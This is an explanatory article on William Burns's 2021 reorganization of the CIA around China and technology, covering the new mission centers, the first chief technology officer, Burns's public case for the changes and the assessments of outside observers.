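# William J. Burns's 2021 reorganization of the CIA around China and technology

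## What the CIA changed in October 2021

On October 7, 2021, William J. Burns, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), announced a reorganization of the agency around China and technology. The CIA, the main foreign espionage service of the United States, gathers secrets abroad, many of them from people, and analyzes them for the president and other policymakers. Burns created one unit to coordinate all of the agency's work on China and another for technology and a handful of worldwide problems. He also created the agency's first post of Chief Technology Officer (CTO), closed the separate units for Iran and Korea, and moved their work into larger regional units.

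Burns spent 33 years in the foreign service, including terms as ambassador to Jordan and to Russia, according to *The Hon. William J. Burns*, a biography from INSA, an association of intelligence professionals. He took the oath as CIA director on March 19, 2021, the first career diplomat to hold the job, and stayed until January 2025.

### Directorates and mission centers

CIA officers build their careers in directorates, permanent branches that each handle one type of work. There were five in 2021, and the CIA describes their jobs in a guide to its offices. The Directorate of Operations collects human intelligence (secret information from people, usually recruited agents) and carries out covert action. The Directorate of Analysis writes assessments for the president, other officials and the military. Science and Technology supplies technical means of spying, and Support handles whatever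 else a mission needs. Digital Innovation ran cyber work and computer systems until it became the Directorate of Mission Systems in 2026, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*.

Directorates hire people, train them and manage their careers. Much of the work on a particular problem happens in a mission center, a unit for one region or issue that brings together officers from different directorates. The CIA's *Ask Molly* (2024), a question-and-answer column for the public, compares directorates to the branches of the US military and mission centers to its combatant commands. A soldier trained by the army may work beside sailors and pilots in a regional command. Likewise, an analyst of Russian politics would belong to the Directorate of Analysis but work in the Europe and Eurasia Mission Center, alongside the case officers who recruit agents in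 the region.

John Brennan, director under President Obama, built this system in 2015. Dilanian (2015) reported in *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul* that, before then, case officers typically worked for different bosses, in different offices, from the analysts who interpreted their intelligence. The most prominent of the few exceptions was the Counterterrorism Center, where the two groups had spent a decade side by side pursuing al-Qaida. Brennan complained that for many parts of the world no single person was accountable for the spying. In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, Brennan (2015) told staff that an assistant director would run each center and answer for its whole mission. The heads of the directorates would remain in charge of professional standards and officer development. CIA stations abroad, most of them inside embassies, stayed as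 they were, so the case officers in one embassy might work for several different centers.

The CIA opened ten centers on October 1, 2015. Six covered regions (Africa, East Asia and Pacific, Europe and Eurasia, Near East, South and Central Asia, and Western Hemisphere) and four covered issues (counterintelligence, counterterrorism, weapons and counterproliferation, and "global issues") (CIA, 2015).

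Some people opposed mixing analysts and operators. Analysts may find it harder to doubt a source when the case officer who recruited that source works alongside them. The head of the operations arm retired in January 2015 after voicing concerns about the plan, two former officials told Dilanian, though Brennan denied that the plan was the reason. Burns did not reopen the dispute in 2021. He said he was making "smart adjustments" to Brennan's framework and did not want to reinvent the wheel, according to CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*.

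Brennan's framework allowed such adjustments. Mike Pompeo, the next director, added centers for Korea and Iran in 2017. The CIA's *Message from the Director* (2017), an internal notice that the agency released six years later, told staff that mission centers "will stand up and be eliminated to meet national needs."

China had no center of its own in these years and came under the East Asia and Pacific center. When Pompeo announced the Korea center, Bruce Klingner, a Heritage Foundation researcher who had worked for the CIA, told a reporter that China and Russia had no such center, according to Defense One's *CIA Opens a New Office To Watch North Korea* (2017).

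In August 2021, when Burns was still considering a separate China center, three current and former officials told Bloomberg anonymously that it would make it easier to get staff, money and senior attention for work on China (*CIA weighs creating special China unit in bid to out-spy Beijing*).

### The two new centers

The October announcement resulted from reviews that Burns had started that spring. According to the CIA (2021), the reviews covered China, technology, people and partnerships.

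The China Mission Center came first in the announcement and drew most of the press attention. Burns, who called the Chinese government the century's most important geopolitical threat, said the center would unify the agency's existing work on China. The center mainly changed who coordinated that work. Officers across the CIA had been collecting and analyzing intelligence on China for decades, and many would continue to do so from other centers. Merchant (2021), in *CIA creates working group on China as threats keep rising*, reported two concrete steps: weekly director-level meetings to drive the agency's China strategy, and a push to recruit Chinese speakers.

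In *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, a speech at Georgia Tech, Burns (2022) said that the CIA had established the center "this past January", about three months after the announcement. He also said that it was the only one of the agency's dozen or so mission centers focused on a single country.

The second unit was the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, the "technology mission center" for short. The CIA gave it four subjects:

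- new and emerging technologies, meaning fast-developing fields such as artificial intelligence, advanced chips, quantum computing and biotechnology
- economic security
- climate change
- global health

The CIA grouped subjects as different as chips and epidemics as global issues "critical to US competitiveness", a phrase that suits chips better. A senior official added humanitarian disasters to the list in a Reuters report, published by Inquirer as *CIA creating high-level unit to focus on China* (2021).

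The old center for global issues probably explains some of the mixture. It was one of the ten centers Brennan opened, but it was not on the list of eleven that the CIA published in December 2024. Burns did not say in his announcement what would happen to it. Most likely, the technology mission center took over its work and put technology first. The number of centers is consistent with this. Brennan's ten and Pompeo's two made twelve, and removing Iran, Korea and Global Issues and adding Burns's two gives eleven.

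Burns told the Georgia Tech audience that the technology mission center would collect and analyze intelligence about foreign technology, and that it was also part of an effort to build open relationships with American technology companies. Its intelligence work overlapped with the China center's. In *CIA will focus on China with new mission center*, CNN's Alex Marquardt reported that a senior CIA official acknowledged the overlap, calling technology the main area of competition with China. The official would not say who would lead either center. Burns's successor, John Ratcliffe, has since dissolved the technology mission center and moved its functions into other offices, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*.

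### Why Iran and Korea lost their centers

Burns closed the Korea and Iran Mission Centers, both less than five years old, and returned Korea's work to East Asia and Pacific and Iran's to Near East. The CIA had set up the Korea center to deal with North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile programs (CIA 2017), and nobody at the agency suggested in 2021 that those programs had become less dangerous. Burns named a "provocative North Korea" and a "hostile Iran" among the threats the CIA would keep watching closely.

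The official reason was that Iran and Korea are regional issues "in a lot of ways", while "China is really global", as the senior official told Marquardt. On this view, a single-country center makes sense only when the country is active in every region, because no regional center could then cover all of its activities.

A US official also told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the change was purely organizational and that neither country would lose resources. This is hard to check because the CIA's spending on each country is secret, and the official was anonymous and had an obvious interest in reassuring allies and Congress. It is also hard to reconcile with what Bloomberg's sources had said two months before. If a separate center makes it easier to win staff, money and attention, losing one should make it harder, though perhaps not until the next budget. Rodney Faraon,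 a former CIA analyst of China, said in the CNN report that the mergers were probably about resources and bureaucratic convenience, and did not mean that Iran and Korea mattered less.

### An illustration: a chip plant in Brazil

To illustrate the new division of labor, suppose that a Chinese chip company, quietly backed by Beijing, plans a factory in Brazil. The CIA has not published rules for dividing up such a case, so the assignments below are only inferences from the centers' names and stated subjects.

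| What Washington wants to know | Likely center before the change | Likely center after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the company, and what does Beijing want from the plant? | East Asia and Pacific | China |
| How advanced are the chips, and who would come to depend on them? | Global Issues | Transnational and Technology |
| What has the Brazilian government promised in return? | Western Hemisphere | Western Hemisphere |
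| Could the chips end up in missiles? | Weapons and Counterproliferation | Weapons and Counterproliferation |
| Are Chinese spies using the project as cover? | Counterintelligence | Counterintelligence, with China |

Most of the same people would work on the plant with or without the reorganization. A case officer at the station in Brazil might try to recruit someone inside the project, an analyst at headquarters would write up the intelligence, and both would still belong to their directorates. The reorganization changed who coordinates their work. Before, the China specialists sat in a center whose region ended in the Pacific and whose assistant director was also responsible for many other countries. Afterward, an assistant director responsible only for China could claim an interest in the plant wherever the company built it.

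The new structure also has a drawback. The China Mission Center and the Transnational and Technology Mission Center both have a strong claim to cover a Chinese chip factory, so someone has to decide which center leads.

### People and hiring

Several other measures concerned staff, including the CIA Technology Fellows program, which would bring outside experts into the agency for one or two years. Burns later described it as an exchange, since it would also let CIA officers spend time in private industry.

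The agency also promised faster hiring. Background checks and security clearances could take years, and Deputy Director David Cohen had called the process "way too long" the month before. Merchant reported a goal of six months on average, while the senior official who spoke to Marquardt said less than a year. The CIA itself committed only to shortening the process significantly.

Patja, Priess and Rasser (2021), in *The Lawfare Podcast*, also listed a corporate board for technology issues among the changes. The CIA's press release did not mention the board.

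Burns put Cohen in charge of carrying out these changes. Cohen had also been deputy director during an earlier reorganization, and in March 2015 he joined Brennan to brief reporters on the original mission centers.

### The first Chief Technology Officer

Burns created the CTO post in October 2021 but did not fill it for more than six months. On April 29, 2022, the CIA named Nand Mulchandani, who had spent more than 25 years in Silicon Valley and the Defense Department (CIA, 2022). He started that June, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Nand Mulchandani*.

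Mulchandani came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office for bringing AI into military use, where he had been chief technology officer and then acting director. Before that he had led four software startups, which Oracle, VMware, Cisco and Citrix bought. He said on the CIA's podcast that after selling his last company he went back to university and prepared a run for political office that never happened. Someone then introduced him to Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who was setting up the center and needed a technologist. They agreed on the job within half an hour, though Mulchandani had never been to the Pentagon.

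Burns wanted a senior adviser on technology who would also design a long-term technology strategy. The CIA said Mulchandani would make sure the agency used the latest innovations and would watch for the next ones. He would report directly to Burns, according to The Record's *CIA announces first-ever chief technology officer*.

The technology mission center dealt mainly with other countries' technology and the CTO with the CIA's own, though both were supposed to court private companies. The CTO did not obviously command many people. Burns said that nearly a third of CIA officers worked mainly on technology, digital or cyber matters, but they had their own chiefs in the directorates, and the published duties did not put Mulchandani, the CTO, above those chiefs. His influence would have to come from persuasion and access to the director. He described his office as an "all Agency technology play"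 that drew people together from different directorates and mission centers. To encourage this, he had the walls between a group of small rooms at headquarters removed and held meetings in the open, which he admitted unsettled some colleagues. He had finished the technology strategy by the time the CIA (2023) released the interview on March 9, 2023.

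## Burns's case for the two centers

Burns argued publicly for the reorganization from the summer before he announced it until the month he left office. His immediate predecessor gave no media interviews, as Mary Louise Kelly of NPR pointed out when she interviewed Burns in July 2021. He gave several, and also spoke at universities and security conferences. He repeated many of the same lines, so his reasoning is easy to follow, but it is harder to test because he was defending his own decisions, often to students he hoped to hire or companies he hoped to work with, and could not describe the secret operations that might have proved him right.

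### Why China should have its own center

His argument starts from the view that China was a greater long-term threat than Russia. In *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, a lecture at Ditchley, a conference house in England, Burns (2023) argued that China was the only country that both wanted to remake the world order and was gaining the strength to do so. He considered Russia, which was then fighting the biggest war in Europe since 1945, the more immediate threat, but he thought it was declining while China was rising.

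Burns objected to how China's leaders used their power, not to the country's growth itself. At Georgia Tech in 2022, he said Beijing had hacked at least 150 American companies in the previous few years to steal secrets and was trying to build up to 1,000 nuclear warheads. He also said it had detained a million of its own citizens because they were Muslim and had lured other countries into crushing debt. He added that China had been the top trading partner of 12 countries in 2001 and was now that of 120.

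The trade figures are relevant to Burns's next premise, that the rivalry with China takes place almost everywhere. In February 2023 he told an audience at Georgetown University that the contest with the Soviet Union had been mainly military and ideological, while the one with China was also economic and technological and extended "from cyberspace to space itself", according to the CIA's *Trainor Award Ceremony IHO William J. Burns* (2023). The comparison slightly understates the technological rivalry with the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite, but the Soviet economy never had China's commercial reach.

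This meant that CIA officers with no formal connection to China were already working on it. In the July 2021 interview, Burns said that his officers' work in Africa had a lot to do with how well the United States competed with China. When Kelly asked whether the agency had enough Mandarin speakers, he said it needed more, but it also needed people who could find their way around African societies and build influence there better than the Chinese could. Later, after a trip to Fiji, he joked that his claim to fame might be that he was the first CIA director to visit the Pacific island countries.

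If every regional center does some of the China work, and each has its own head and emergencies, nobody is responsible for the whole. The China Mission Center was meant to be what Burns, speaking at Ditchley, called a "central mechanism for coordinating work on the China mission".

China's importance alone would not have justified giving it its own center. Burns also ranked Russia very high and said it had taken up much of the agency's attention in his first 18 months, yet he did not give it a center. China differs in its global reach, a distinction that also appears in the official reason for closing the Iran and Korea centers. But the difference is one of degree, since Russia is also active far from its borders. In the same Georgetown conversation, Burns complained that the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, was expanding its influence in Mali and Burkina Faso.

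Burns also wanted the CIA's director to give China regular attention. The Stanford Daily's *‘Profound changes’* (2021) reports that, two weeks after the announcement, he told a Stanford audience that the new weekly meetings on China were modeled on those his predecessors had held on counterterrorism for two decades. The precedent is a good one, since the CIA's counterterrorism work had both a strong center and the director's attention. But a director can hold weekly meetings without creating a center, so the meetings are not an argument for one.

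A better argument is that some crisis will always compete for a director's time, while the head of a China center has no other country to cover and can keep working on China. Russia invaded Ukraine less than five months after the announcement, and by January 2025 Burns had been to Ukraine 14 times, as he told NPR (2025) in an exit interview. He was also helping to negotiate a ceasefire in Gaza. Burns came close to making this argument in the interview when he described China and technology as long-term priorities that the CIA had to invest in while it dealt with terrorism and two wars.

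Burns also cited the CIA's budget in making his case. "Priorities aren't real unless budgets follow them," he said at Ditchley, where he reported that China's share had more than doubled in two years. He had set a goal of doubling the number of Mandarin-speaking officers and was adding China posts abroad, much as the agency had stationed Soviet specialists around the world during the Cold War.

All of this follows from China's importance, and the CIA could have done it under the old structure. The new money was for China work across the whole agency. A center could improve on this by deciding where the people and money should go, but Burns spoke of coordination, not command. If the center could only coordinate, it would have to persuade the regional centers to put China ahead of their own concerns, and the director's weekly meeting might then matter more than the center.

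### The Chinese government and the Chinese people

Burns consistently distinguished China's government from its people. The CIA's October 2021 announcement identified the government as the threat, and at Georgia Tech he extended the point to Americans of Chinese or Asian descent, calling it "a profound mistake to conflate the two". When a student at Stanford asked about the suspicions of foreign loyalty that Asian Americans face when they enter public service, Burns replied that he had spent seven months telling his workforce, in writing and in person, that the agency's concern was the Chinese leadership. At Ditchley he credited the Chinese people with their country's economic transformation.

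The distinction also matters for recruitment. The CIA wanted to hire more Mandarin speakers, and it needs Chinese citizens who will risk working with it. Both groups would be harder to recruit if the agency seemed hostile to Chinese people in general.

The speeches cannot establish whether the agency lived up to the principle, for example when its security staff assessed an applicant with relatives in China. Burns reported record hiring of minority officers, but that category is much too broad to answer the student's question.

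### Three arguments about technology

Burns often called technology the main arena for competition with China. In March 2023, he told a Senate hearing that it was also the main factor in the CIA's future as an intelligence service, according to Reuters' *CIA future will be defined by US technology race with China*. That July, he said that the agency's use of emerging technologies would "make or break us", and he mentioned supply chains and spying techniques in the same remarks (transcript in Aspen Security Forum, *Fireside Chat with William Burns*, 2023). These statements combine a claim about what the CIA should study with a claim about how its officers can work safely. He often added a claim about private companies. The three claims should be considered separately because they require different remedies.

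The CIA had spent decades learning about foreign weapons, and Burns wanted it to understand civilian technologies equally well. He told a cybersecurity conference in September 2022 that policymakers needed help with weak points in supply chains and with competition in semiconductors, quantum computing and synthetic biology, according to the CIA's *Billington CyberSecurity Summit Fireside Chat* (2022).

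At Ditchley, Burns argued that supply chains mattered so much because relying on one country was dangerous, as the pandemic had shown with medical supplies and the war in Ukraine had shown with energy. He said no country wanted to depend on a "cartel of one" for critical minerals and technologies. He thought cutting all economic ties with China would be foolish, and he favored finding additional suppliers and protecting America's technological lead.

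For a policy like that, officials have to know in detail which products really depend on China, who else could make them and how quickly Chinese firms are catching up. The supply chain for an advanced chip also runs through several countries, so no regional center would cover all of it. This is his best technology argument for a dedicated unit, and it works the same way as his China argument. It does not quite show that the unit had to be new, because the CIA already had a center for global issues and could have given it more technology analysts.

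His second claim was that surveillance technology endangers CIA officers and the people who spy for them. At Georgia Tech, Burns asked the students to imagine walking to class while a traffic camera captured their faces and their phones recorded where they went and what they looked at. This is harmless for a student, but a CIA officer in a hostile country may be on the way to meet an agent who is risking her life. The officer may need a phone to reach her, and the phone tracks the officer. Data from the phone and from perhaps a hundred cameras within a couple of blocks goes to a government that is building a profile of the officer. If its security service works out what the officer is doing, both the officer and the agent could go to jail, or worse. Intelligence officers call this kind of monitoring ubiquitous technical surveillance.

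At the Billington conference, Burns said rivals were using artificial intelligence to search years of old data for patterns in the CIA's activities. An officer can therefore meet an agent unnoticed and still expose the agent years later, when a program compares phone records and camera footage that nobody had thought to connect.

China was an especially difficult place for the CIA to work. The day after the announcement, Myre noted in *With the China Mission Center, the CIA refocuses on the changing world* that China had dismantled a big part of the CIA's network there about a decade earlier and had tightened its surveillance since.

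The danger is serious, but it does little to justify a technology mission center. Officers who meet agents need better equipment, better cover and different training, which are mainly the job of the directorates that run operations and build equipment. Burns's answer was to transform the agency's tools and tradecraft and to use the same technology against its rivals. He did not expect machines to take over the work, and said at Ditchley that there would always be secrets only a human could collect.

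Burns said at Billington that the CIA had to work more closely with private companies to understand the pace of innovation and keep up with China's intelligence services. Sixty or seventy years earlier, he said, the federal government spent so heavily on research that it could to some extent drive innovation, but companies had since taken on more of that role. His interviewer was the vice president for national security at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company.

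Some of this cooperation took place outside the technology mission center. CIA Labs, another new program, supported research with universities and companies. In an April 2023 speech at Rice University, Burns said the agency had set up labs with universities and startups in fields including quantum computing, biotechnology, machine learning and robotics, according to Russia Matters' *CIA Chief Outlines 4 Areas of Strategic Importance* (2023). The CIA had also worked with companies before, and Burns mentioned at Ditchley that it was an early investor in the technology that became Google Earth.

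A single office might still help a startup that has something useful to offer but doesn't know whom to call. But faster clearances and easier movement between jobs probably matter at least as much, and pay certainly does. Burns admitted at Billington that the government would never match the technology industry's salaries. Instead, he offered recruits fascinating problems and a chance to serve their country.

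Burns described the technology mission center differently on different occasions. At Georgia Tech he said it would both do intelligence work and form partnerships with industry. At Georgetown, answering a question about climate change and corrupt governments, he presented it as a way to put more collectors and analysts on those subjects and on pandemics. At Aspen he brought it up in an answer about election security. In *Spycraft and Statecraft*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Burns (2024) mentioned only its partnerships with the private sector. These accounts are compatible, but they leave it unclear which of the center's tasks had priority.

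The "transnational" half of the center is the hardest to fit into Burns's argument, though he cared about it. He told a student at Georgia Tech that climate change was the biggest existential threat to the United States, and at Ditchley he said that such shared problems threatened international order as much as any rival power did. The CIA's role was to assess how a changing climate might destabilize fragile countries and how other governments were approaching the problem.

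That is a reason to assign people to climate change and pandemics, but it does not explain why they should share a center with chip specialists. Biotechnology comes closest to connecting the two groups' work. Burns said it could produce extraordinary climate and health solutions but could lead to catastrophe if misused.

### What Burns said about artificial intelligence

In written questions for Burns's confirmation hearing in February 2021, the Senate Intelligence Committee raised the idea that adopting artificial intelligence (AI) quickly could help offset the larger numbers of China's intelligence services. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Burns said he would follow through on the agency's existing plans to adopt it. The October announcement mentions "new and emerging technologies" but not AI, though his answer to the Senate suggests that this omission means little.

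In 2022 Burns talked about AI largely as something rivals were good at. At Georgia Tech he put it first in a list of technologies in which China had become a leader, and he warned about fake video and audio. But he also mentioned that CIA specialists were building AI applications to sort through large amounts of data. At Billington that September, he warned that rivals could use AI to search old records.

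OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and by the Ditchley lecture of July 2023 Burns's emphasis had changed. He said newer models were already outperforming humans on graduate-level entrance exams. At the CIA, he thought AI would mainly help analysts, who had far more material than they could read. It could find patterns in public and secret data that people could not, leaving officers free to judge what mattered to policymakers.

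The *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in January 2024, makes the same case and adds a reassurance: "AI won't replace human analysts, but it is already empowering them." Burns meant that software would digest the material and people would make the judgments. He gave no reason to think that AI would remain limited to digesting material as it improved, so the sentence is best read as a statement of how he meant to use it.

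The Washington Times reported in May 2024 that the CIA was preparing for an "infinite race" with China over AI and other top technology. Mulchandani, the agency's CTO, credited Burns with making technology a major intelligence objective.

Burns gave the most concrete account that September in *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, a *Financial Times* article he wrote with Richard Moore, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (Burns and Moore, 2024). They said that their services were already using generative AI to summarize material, suggest ideas and help find key information "in a sea of data". They were also training AI to "red team" their own operations, looking for weaknesses as an enemy would. Burns had warned at Billington that a rival could search years of data for signs of a CIA operation, so it makes sense for the CIA to run the same search first.

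In his January 2025 exit interview with NPR, Burns said that the agency was making better use of AI for operations officers as well as analysts, but he gave no example of what it did for the operations officers. He did not say in any of these statements how many people used the tools, how often the tools made mistakes or whether they had improved any particular judgment. His statements establish that the CIA used AI, but they can't establish how much it helped without those details, which may well be secret.

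AI supports the case for the reorganization in two ways. The agency has to follow what Chinese AI laboratories can do, which is natural work for the technology mission center. Giving every analyst a good AI tool takes money, computing power and someone with the authority to make the agency's systems work together, so it is a much better argument for the CTO post than for a new center.

### Rules for technology

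Burns also worried about how fast AI and the other new technologies were developing. At Ditchley he said that progress was outstripping "our expectations, imaginations and capacity to govern", and he thought biotechnology was the clearest case. He called technology a main arena of competition and also a field in which "some basic partnership is crucial to set rules of the road". He did not name the partners, but he had just complained that competition with China and Russia got in the way of cooperation on shared problems, so he presumably meant that rivals would have to agree on some of the rules.

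This is hard to reconcile with his other aims. In the same lecture, he said that technological leadership had let the United States and its allies set rules and standards that protected their interests and values, and that China's leaders understood this as well as anyone. Each side therefore has a reason to get ahead before it negotiates. Burns acknowledged the difficulty in general terms, saying that competition made cooperation harder and that governments would have to manage both.

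Burns did not say what the rules should cover or how to check that a rival was obeying them. This was probably partly because CIA directors are supposed to inform policy, not make it. Burns often joked that he had asked colleagues in the White House Situation Room to kick him under the table if he strayed into policymaking. He also did not argue that negotiators would need good intelligence on foreign laboratories, which would have been another justification for the technology mission center. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, published six months later, repeats much of the Ditchley lecture but omits the passage about rules.

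## How outsiders judged the reorganization

Before announcing the reorganization, Burns explained it to former CIA directors, and the agency briefed congressional leaders, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Reorganization to Place New Focus on China* (2021). Several of the former directors said the changes made sense. The doubters were mostly former intelligence officers and people who study the agency. They questioned whether a new center at headquarters would do much for the slow and dangerous work of recruiting spies, though few disputed that China should come first.

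### Congress and the former directors

Marco Rubio of Florida, the top Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the China center. Merchant quoted him as saying that every part of the government should reflect great power competition "in message, structure, and action." Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democrat who chaired the committee, agreed that the intelligence agencies had to adapt and said he looked forward to working with the CIA to make sure that its changes "meet the challenges we are facing." His statement reads more as a promise of oversight than an endorsement. Neither senator said what results he expected.

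In September 2020, before the reorganization, the House Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence agencies had "not sufficiently adapted" to China's rise, according to Defense One's *CIA Creates China Center To Shift To Great Power Competition* (2021). The committee recommended broader mentoring for new China analysts and more streamlined regional reporting on Beijing. A China center could help with both changes, though the agencies could make them without one.

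Brennan, whose structure Burns was keeping, told The New York Times that if any country deserved its own center, China did. Leon Panetta, another Obama-era director, told Politico that China was "a very hard target" and that a center devoted to it made sense. Kasonta (2021) quoted Panetta's remark in an otherwise hostile article for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency under George W. Bush, said at a conference in Georgia that autumn that he had told Burns three times, "you've got to go to China." His remark appears in *As U.S. spies look to the future, one target stands out*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Hayden was endorsing the focus on China, which the CIA could also have pursued under its old structure.

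### How a China center might help

Rodney Faraon, the former CIA analyst of China, explained to Marquardt how a center might improve spying. When operations officers and analysts work closely together, he said, the agency chooses better people to recruit and understands its sources better. For example, an analyst who follows a ministry every day may know which official sees the papers Washington wants, and a case officer may know why a source would exaggerate. Faraon also thought the change brought the CIA into line with its counterparts at the State and Defense Departments.

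John Doyon, a former CIA officer and the executive vice president of INSA, told Defense One that the center would break down barriers inside the agency. He also expected it to attract talent, because ambitious officers "want to go where the action is." Dustin Carmack, a Heritage Foundation researcher who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, called the center the natural next step after the intelligence agencies raised China-related spending by 20 percent in their 2021 budget.

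Michael Morell, a former deputy director, told CBS News that Burns had made "exactly the right set of moves." Morell said Brennan had designed the CIA for "plug-and-play" centers and Burns was using the design as intended. But the design also makes centers easy to close, and the CIA had just closed its Iran and Korea centers after four years.

Joshua Huminski, who directs an intelligence program at the Center for the Study of the Presidency & Congress, doubted the mission center model itself. In *The CIA's next mission*, published in The Hill, he traced it to the Counterterrorism Center and the military's special operations command, whose teams could raid a building, study what they found and raid the next one the same night. Spying on Beijing takes much longer, because a junior Chinese official whom the CIA recruits at an embassy in Africa may need years of careful handling before he rises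 to a job with access to important secrets.

Huminski still thought a China center could make sense if it had enough money and staff. He considered the spread of such centers outdated because analysts and operations officers were no longer as separate as they had been in the Cold War. He and Doyon therefore disagreed about how many barriers remained. David Cohen, the deputy director, told the Georgia conference that the CIA had come to realize it needed to "enhance and synchronize" its China work. That suggests Doyon was closer to the truth, though Cohen was defending a change he was in charge of carrying out.

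One could also object to taking China out of its regional center. The CIA was returning Iran and Korea to their regional centers because it considered them regional issues, but China's dealings with Taiwan, Japan and North Korea are largely regional too. The new arrangement also put North Korea and China, its main ally, in different centers. The agency justified the separate center by citing China's global reach. Joseph DeTrani, a former CIA director of East Asia operations who might have been expected to object, appeared on WTOP's *The CIA's new China Mission Center* to discuss how the center would benefit the agency.

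### Agents, languages and careers

An anonymous former senior intelligence officer gave the harshest verdict, in Breaking Defense's *CIA's New China Mission Center* (2021). The officer complained that Burns was keeping Brennan's structure, which the officer said had "emasculated" the mission of stealing secrets. The officer predicted a hiring surge, analysts in charge and a new office building in the Virginia suburbs, but argued that case officers need to be overseas to get access to their targets. Given the CIA's "poor record against the Chinese," the officer said, the agency should start with basic tradecraft and counterintelligence (catching and blocking the other side's spies).

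The known parts of that record support the officer. The New York Times reported that some former officials blamed the loss of the CIA's network in China on a breach of the agency's secret communications system. Others blamed a former CIA officer who was later convicted of giving secrets to China. Better coordination of China work would not obviously have prevented either.

The agency planned to send more China experts abroad, as the officer wanted, though it might not be able to put more of them in China itself. Cohen had said of tradecraft in September that the CIA could not "roll back the clock 30 years" and was learning to work secretly under constant surveillance.

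Critics who gave their names were milder. Nick Eftimiades, who had served in the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Breaking Defense that the center was "one step in the right direction," but that the CIA still had to develop language skills, knowledge of Chinese culture and expertise in cyber, science and engineering. He said it had taken decades to learn as much about the Soviet Union, and he hoped the center would turn to universities for help.

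Eftimiades also wanted the center to help the FBI and other departments protect American companies from Chinese spying. Anna Puglisi, a former intelligence official who specialized in China, explained at the Georgia conference that this would be hard because American defenses concentrate on illegal acts and direct military uses, while China also gathers technology through universities and ordinary business. A CIA center could warn people about these methods, but the agency has no police powers in the United States. The CIA does not appear to have replied to Eftimiades's proposal.

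Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer who then ran an intelligence program at Harvard, said at the conference that nobody can "flip a switch" and have well-placed agents in China, because officers first have to know the language and culture well enough to build deep trust. Such people were scarce. Robert Ashley, who led the DIA until 2020, told Defense One that he could probably count the agency's really deep China experts on one hand. Cynthia Strand, who had retired after 35 years at the CIA, said that a fluent Mandarin speaker with an advanced AI degree who would accept a government salary was "quite a unicorn." By then she worked for Primer, whose software translates and summarizes documents, so she had a commercial interest in the shortage. Myre pointed out that filling the gap from within, by turning the CIA's Middle East specialists into China specialists, would be a big change.

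Hiring rules may make the shortage worse. On ChinaTalk's *The CIA's China Capabilities* in 2023, Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA official for East Asia, discussed the importance of hiring people who have lived in China. Luttwak (2025), a strategist and former CIA contractor, argued that the agency's security forms keep out such applicants by requiring them to list every place they have slept and everyone they have dealt with. He was writing about Ratcliffe's plans for the agency, not the 2021 reorganization, and his main evidence was the rejection of one research assistant who knew two difficult languages.

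According to Marquardt, Cohen had told a conference in September 2021 that the CIA would use technology to identify applicants who were not going to pass and remove them early. That would speed up hiring for everyone else, but if the screening rejects the wrong people, it would still reject them, just earlier in the process.

The CIA's best reply to the argument about people was a new policy on officers' assignments and training, which it would not discuss. For most of the period after the September 11 attacks, operations officers had considerable freedom to move between assignments. Lillis reported in *After 20 years of anti-terror work, CIA gets back to spycraft basics* that the new policy would give mission centers more control over an officer's postings, language study and other training until later in the officer's career. In theory, this would help the CIA staff places such as West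 Africa, where China invests heavily in infrastructure but few officers want to go. Thad Troy, a former station chief who had no knowledge of the new policy, said that developing real expertise in a region takes ten years or more of work on it.

If Lillis's sources were right, changing the CIA's structure could also help build its skills. A center with power over careers can have an officer learn Mandarin and then keep that officer on China, and it would not have to rely on persuasion alone. But the other centers gained the same power, so the China center could still lose an argument over an officer who belonged to the Africa center.

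Culture may be harder to change than career rules. An October 2021 commentary published by Chanakya Forum, an Indian website, argued that the wars after 2001 had replaced quiet meetings in European cities with military convoys, and that the reorganization would mean little unless the CIA relearned the older kind of spying. The new career policy was partly a return to older practice, which partly answers this criticism. Just Security's *CIA Is Losing Its Best and Brightest*, written by a former officer before the reorganization, said that many case officers considered themselves superior to their colleagues, an attitude that seating them beside analysts would not change.

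### Fear of political pressure

Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military and former attaché in Beijing, told Breaking Defense that political appointees usually lead such centers and may hold back assessments that the officials who appointed them do not want to hear. He cited the flawed intelligence on Iraqi weapons given to George W. Bush, the assessments of Vietnam given to Lyndon Johnson, and the advice to John Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion could work.

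Wortzel acknowledged that he had never worked for the CIA, and his description does not fit its mission centers well. For example, Michael D'Andrea, who ran the Iran center that Burns was closing, was a career officer. All three of Wortzel's examples date from before Brennan's reorganization, so they show that politics can distort intelligence under any structure. The Bay of Pigs was a covert action, and Brookings' *The CIA and the Cult of Reorganization*, an article about Brennan's plan, argued that close contact with operators threatens analysts' integrity only in covert action, a small part of the agency's work.

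Wortzel's concern applies better to the weekly China meeting. Burns, a presidential appointee, ran it, and analysts could learn there what he hoped to hear. Neither Burns nor the CIA seems to have answered Wortzel publicly.

### The technology measures

Morell thought the CIA had the most room to grow in technology, because that area was changing fastest and the agency had "a long way to go." Most reporters nevertheless focused on China. Patja and colleagues devoted a podcast to the technology measures on October 12, 2021, in which David Priess interviewed Martijn Rasser about the mission center, the CTO, the fellows program and the corporate board. Rasser had analyzed emerging technology at the CIA, advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense and been a director at an AI startup before joining the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He was one of the few people who had already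 moved between government and industry in the way the fellows program was meant to encourage.

Combining technology, climate and health in one center drew little criticism. Myre called the center's name "very unwieldy" but explained its broader remit by saying that the coronavirus had upended the world and that the CIA had not monitored pandemics very aggressively. Morell and Faraon both praised the new emphasis on technology without mentioning climate or health. The agency defended the combination only by saying that all these subjects affected American competitiveness.

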